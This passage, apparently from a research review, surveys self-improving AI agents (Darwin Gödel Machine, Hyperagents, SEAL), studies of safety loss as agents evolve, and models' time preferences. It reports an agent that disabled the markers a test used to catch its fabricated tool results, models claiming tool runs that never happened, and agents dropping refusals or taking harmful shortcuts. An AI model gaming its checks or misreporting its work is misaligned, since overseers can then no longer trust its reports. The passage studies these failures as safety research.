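| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
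| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after training on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The last row matters most for learning from failure, because it measures whether the agents improved at programming in general or only at Polyglot. The Huxley-Gödel agent did slightly worse than the starting agent on these harder problems, while the Mendel agent did better. But the samples are small, and on SWE-bench Verified the two systems differ by only three tasks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

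In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't change the designers' instructions for finding improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does tasks and another that edits the whole program, including itself. The researchers kept the tests fixed, and in their main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing which agents to develop.

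On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the earlier system. In another experiment, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Accuracy rose from zero to 71%, but the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. When the researchers stopped the editing part from changing itself, the typical run made no progress on this task.

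Some hyperagents developed a way to learn from their mistakes without being told to. They added a file recording what each edit had done and what to try next. One entry was about an edit that had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions. The reviewer's accuracy was 52%, compared with 61% for an earlier version, and the hyperagent called the edit an over-correction. The next version included explicit grounds for rejecting a paper.

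These habits also helped with a different task. The researchers took hyperagents that had practised on paper reviews and robot training, and used their editing parts to develop agents that grade solutions to mathematics problems. After 50 rounds with the editing part held fixed, the best agents typically reached 63% accuracy, compared with zero when the original editing part was used. When the editing part could keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 64% and new ones 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results show that a system can improve its method of improvement, but not that the process accelerates.

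In the robot experiment, a small example of AI systems doing AI research, hyperagents wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. On a task they hadn't practised, their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard reward that measured the goal directly. Zhang and colleagues supervised the work throughout, choosing the tasks and tests, restricting the programs to isolated environments and logging every change to the code.

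### Cheating the test

In an additional experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine found a shortcut similar to the courier's routine for disguising spoiled goods. The model inside the agents sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result, so the researchers asked the system to fix this. To detect false claims, the test used special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever a tool ran. If the model copied these markers into its own text, the test counted this as a false claim.

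One variant scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving how the agent handled false claims. Another reached a perfect score after only two edits, but only because it had stopped logging the markers the test used to detect false claims, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The edit's stated purpose was to make the log format more structured, so we can't tell from the code whether the model meant to defeat the test, but the search program would have favoured the variant either way.

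The researchers had hidden the test's code from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a more recent system, AIDE², that also keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the test makes deliberate cheating harder, but a variant that cheats by accident will still get a high score.

### Models that choose their own training

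Changing the code around a model does not change its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method that lets a model influence changes to its weights. Given new information, the model writes a "self-edit", which can contain training text and training settings. A program then trains the model on that text, and the change lasts. For example, a model that has read an article might write out the article's implications as separate statements to be trained on.

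The model learns to write good self-edits through reinforcement learning, and its reward is the performance of the updated model. Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on learning new facts and learning a task from a few examples. They call the method a promising step.

SEAL resembles the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent chooses its successor along with its action, but a SEAL model doesn't decide whether to have a successor or what standard to judge it by. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but both projects limit it to training text and settings, which a fixed procedure applies. In the question-answering version of SEAL, the model only fills in a template.

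### What self-improvement does to safety

A system that improves at its tasks may lose other qualities that nobody is measuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses when agents change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order of steps they follow).

The researchers also tested models whose weights had changed through training on problems the models wrote for themselves. Every model became less safe on standard tests, and the researchers noted a decline even where the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models they tracked over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that had learned from its own failures stopped refusing some harmful requests and began to click on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

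To test changes to memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and store strategies from its attempts. To test changes to workflow, they used a search program that ran for 20 rounds, looking for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming exercises. They asked each agent to write harmful software before and after the change, and again with an added safety instruction.

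| Agent and measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose the best. The answer it chose was often the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. Telling the memory agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision only partly restored the original behaviour. The main comparison also doesn't show whether the content of the memories or their mere presence caused the change, since any long block of coding advice might make a model less likely to refuse.

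Another memory test bears more directly on what an agent learns from reward. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records showed that a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. In a medical case, the records showed good ratings for reassuring patients, and an agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents took the harmful shortcut in an average of 71.8% of cases with the records and never without them. Telling the agents to treat memories as references lowered the rate to 51.4%.

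The researchers designed these records to be misleading, so the rates don't measure how often agents would collect such records in normal use. A simulation of 100 customer conversations suggests how an agent could collect them. The agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then concluded that refunds bring good ratings, and by round 60 it was behaving much worse. Because the agent drew this harmful lesson from an apparent success, a system that examined only its failures would have missed it.

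The tool tests measured how often agents behaved unsafely, but didn't compare this with their behavior before they could make tools. Each agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job, then had a chance to reuse it where a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of trials. The paper's introduction reports over 76%, but that is the highest rate for any one model. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects that agents could adopt as tools. The most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of these projects, and 69% when explicitly asked to check for safety.

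*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes both the memory and the tool tests in a broader assessment of AI risks. It measures unsafe responses in the memory test the same way Shao and colleagues did, so it would share any weakness in that measure. Lee and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study in which agents behaved less safely after reusing experience from harmless tasks.

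None of these agents set out to remove its safety training. In the memory test, the agent stored strategies for solving programming problems, and nothing rewarded it for continuing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to discard humane goals while repairing itself. The effect here is similar, but it didn't require the agent to reflect on its goals.

### How models weigh the future

Whether an AI system has reason to rewrite itself also depends on how patient it is and whether its preferences stay the same over time. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers tried to measure both in language models by having them choose between an imaginary $1,000 immediately and various amounts one to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fit GPT-4o's choices, and such curves generally fit larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The researchers left out models whose answers were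 too inconsistent to produce a curve.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) measures the impatience of language models with a questionnaire developed for people. The questionnaire estimates k in the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of an amount A received after D days, and a higher k means more impatience. k was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models, which makes the models three to eight times less impatient by this measure.

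A model with low impatience can still have time-inconsistent preferences. Suppose a model follows the formula with k = 0.005. It values $1,100 in 30 days at 1,100/1.15, or about $957, so it prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth about $354 and the $1,100 about $370, so it prefers to wait for the $1,100. If it kept discounting this way, its preference would switch to the $1,000 as the year passed.

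But these answers all come from a single point in time, so we can't tell from them whether a model's preferences would shift or whether it only doubts that later payments will arrive. A better test would be to have an agent choose between two future payments, let simulated time pass, and then have it choose again. The test could also let the agent pay to make its first choice binding.

These preferences may be too unstable for such a test to tell us much. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let models reason step by step before answering, a model with four billion parameters became more impatient, while one with eight billion became more patient. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the smaller model's internal calculations also made it more likely to choose long-term options, multiplying the odds by about 3.4 at the most effective setting.

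Another test measured whether models account for a deadline when choosing between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the stated deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The four-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models reached that rate using a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

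These tests show whether a model can reason about someone else's time limit, and some strong models can. But a model can follow a deadline in a prompt and still care about what happens after it. Choices about imaginary money don't show whether an agent would protect or remove its own time limit, or how much weight it gives to later episodes while working on a task.

### Testing for a rewrite by choice

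The rewrite condition describes an agent that notices a cost, compares procedures by its own objective and decides that a change is worth making. Current self-editing systems don't show whether a model would do this, because their designers make most of these decisions in advance. The designers set aside computing power for a rewrite, tell the model to make one and choose the score it has to improve. An edit that follows a failure may therefore show that the model is good at following instructions to find faults, rather than that it judged its old procedure too costly.

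Hyperagents come close to a proper test. The part that edits the program receives the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, which is most of what it would need to judge whether another edit is worthwhile. But it is instructed to modify the program however many rounds remain, and in the experiment, making an edit doesn't reduce anything it is trying to obtain.

Researchers could instead let an agent choose whether to rewrite itself. Suppose it solves 60% of its tasks and has just failed an important one. It can carry on as it is, or use the time it would take to do three tasks to install a procedure that would solve 80%. With 20 tasks left, carrying on would solve 12 on average and rewriting would solve 0.8 × 17 = 13.6. With eight left, carrying on would solve 4.8 and rewriting would solve 4. An agent that aims to solve as many tasks as possible should therefore rewrite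 itself in the first case but not in the second, even though the failure was the same in both.

The prompt would have to describe both options without recommending either. To check that the agent was responding to future gains, the researchers could vary only the size of the past loss, which shouldn't affect the choice. They could also offer a procedure that scores well by a standard the agent has no reason to share. An agent that accepted every upgrade would be showing a habit, which it could have picked up from training or from how people write about self-improvement.
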